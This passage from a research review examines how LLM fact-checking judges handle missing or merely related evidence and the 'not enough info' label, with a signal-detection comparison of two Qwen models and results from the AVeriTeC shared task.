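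|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43 | 27 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 21 | 17 | 17 |

Most of these verdicts matched the gold label, so they weren't random. The judges may have used facts from their training despite the instruction. Some of the substitute passages may also have been relevant to the claim, because the researchers had picked passages on similar topics. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore don't treat every verdict in this test as an error.

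A verdict from memory is also hard to score. Without the evidence, the right label is NEI even when the claim is true, but a user who wants to know whether the claim is true still gets a correct answer. The user can't check that answer against the passages, though, and it would read the same if the model's memory were wrong or out of date. To tell whether verdicts came from memory or from useful substitute passages, one could ask the model for a verdict with no passages and have people read the passages behind each remaining verdict.

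Some verdicts come from neither source. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one substitute passage from an unrelated story described "a prank website called React 365". In one version of the Tribunal, both proposing models quoted this passage as evidence against the claim, and the model checking their quotations agreed that it showed the claim came from a prank website. The Tribunal answered "refuted", while both single judges answered NEI.

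The two tests together make it possible to ask whether the larger model is better at noticing missing evidence or just less willing to decide. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's sensitivity from their caution, gives a simple measure. Let $H$ be the share of claims on which a judge gives a verdict with the evidence present, and $F$ the share without it. Sensitivity is

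$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve.

| Judge | Decides with the evidence | Decides without it | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 67.7% | 14.3% | 1.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 48.7% | 7.0% | 1.44 |

The values are nearly equal, and the difference is well within sampling error. The larger model doesn't seem to detect missing evidence any better, but it requires more evidence before it decides. Pavlíček and colleagues reach the same conclusion without this calculation, and describe their models as lying on a single scale from deciding often to deciding rarely. The measure is rough because some claims lack decisive evidence in both tests, but that affects both judges alike.

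Model size doesn't have a consistent effect across studies. Pavlíček and colleagues contrast their result with *Sufficient Context*, a question-answering study by Joren and colleagues. That study found that large models tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when their context was insufficient, while small models abstained or erred even when it was sufficient. GPT-4 on SciTab resembled those large models, and the 27B judge did the opposite. Training can also change the tendency within a single model. Qwen2.5-7B almost entirely lost its ability to recognise hard NEI after fine-tuning on placeholders.

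### Missing evidence and related evidence

A model that answers NEI when the passages are about something else may still fail when they are about the right subject. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* includes 65 NEI claims about Wikipedia. In the small collections, 39 of those claims had no passage on their subject, and the system labelled 38 of them correctly. The other 26 had related passages that the annotators had marked for similar claims, and the system labelled only 11 of those correctly.

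The researchers then replaced the small collections with the whole of Wikipedia, about 20.8 million passages, which include the pages on each claim's subject. Correct answers on the 65 NEI claims fell from 49 to 14, and almost all the errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The total number of correct answers on the supported and refuted claims did not change.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar gap between irrelevant and related evidence in models they had trained on labelled examples. The judge here had no such training, so the gap can arise without shortcuts learned from a training set. But some of the 51 verdicts counted as errors may be correct, because FEVER's annotators could have overlooked evidence that a search of all Wikipedia finds. The researchers didn't check whether the passages justified the new verdicts.

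### The AVeriTeC shared task

Real fact-checking combines these difficulties, because a system has to find its own evidence and few claims are labelled NEI. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams had to use open-weight models on a single GPU and take no more than a minute per claim. The best of the seven entries scored 33.17 per cent on the competition's own measure. Both November 2026 studies cite the paper as finding that no system scored above 0.1 on either the "not enough evidence" or the "conflicting evidence" label.

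The staged system's results suggest why the NEI score can be so low. Only seven of the 100 AVeriTeC claims it was tested on had the NEI label. Given the annotators' evidence, it found six of the seven but also answered NEI to 24 other claims, so its F1 on the label was 0.32. When it had to search archived web pages instead, it found one of the seven. These figures are imprecise because so few claims had the label, but they show that a low score on a rare label can result from needless NEI answers as well as missed ones. A system that gives too many needless NEI answers may need a less strict prompt or fewer rules, while one that reaches verdicts from related but inconclusive passages needs a stricter test of whether those passages settle the claim.
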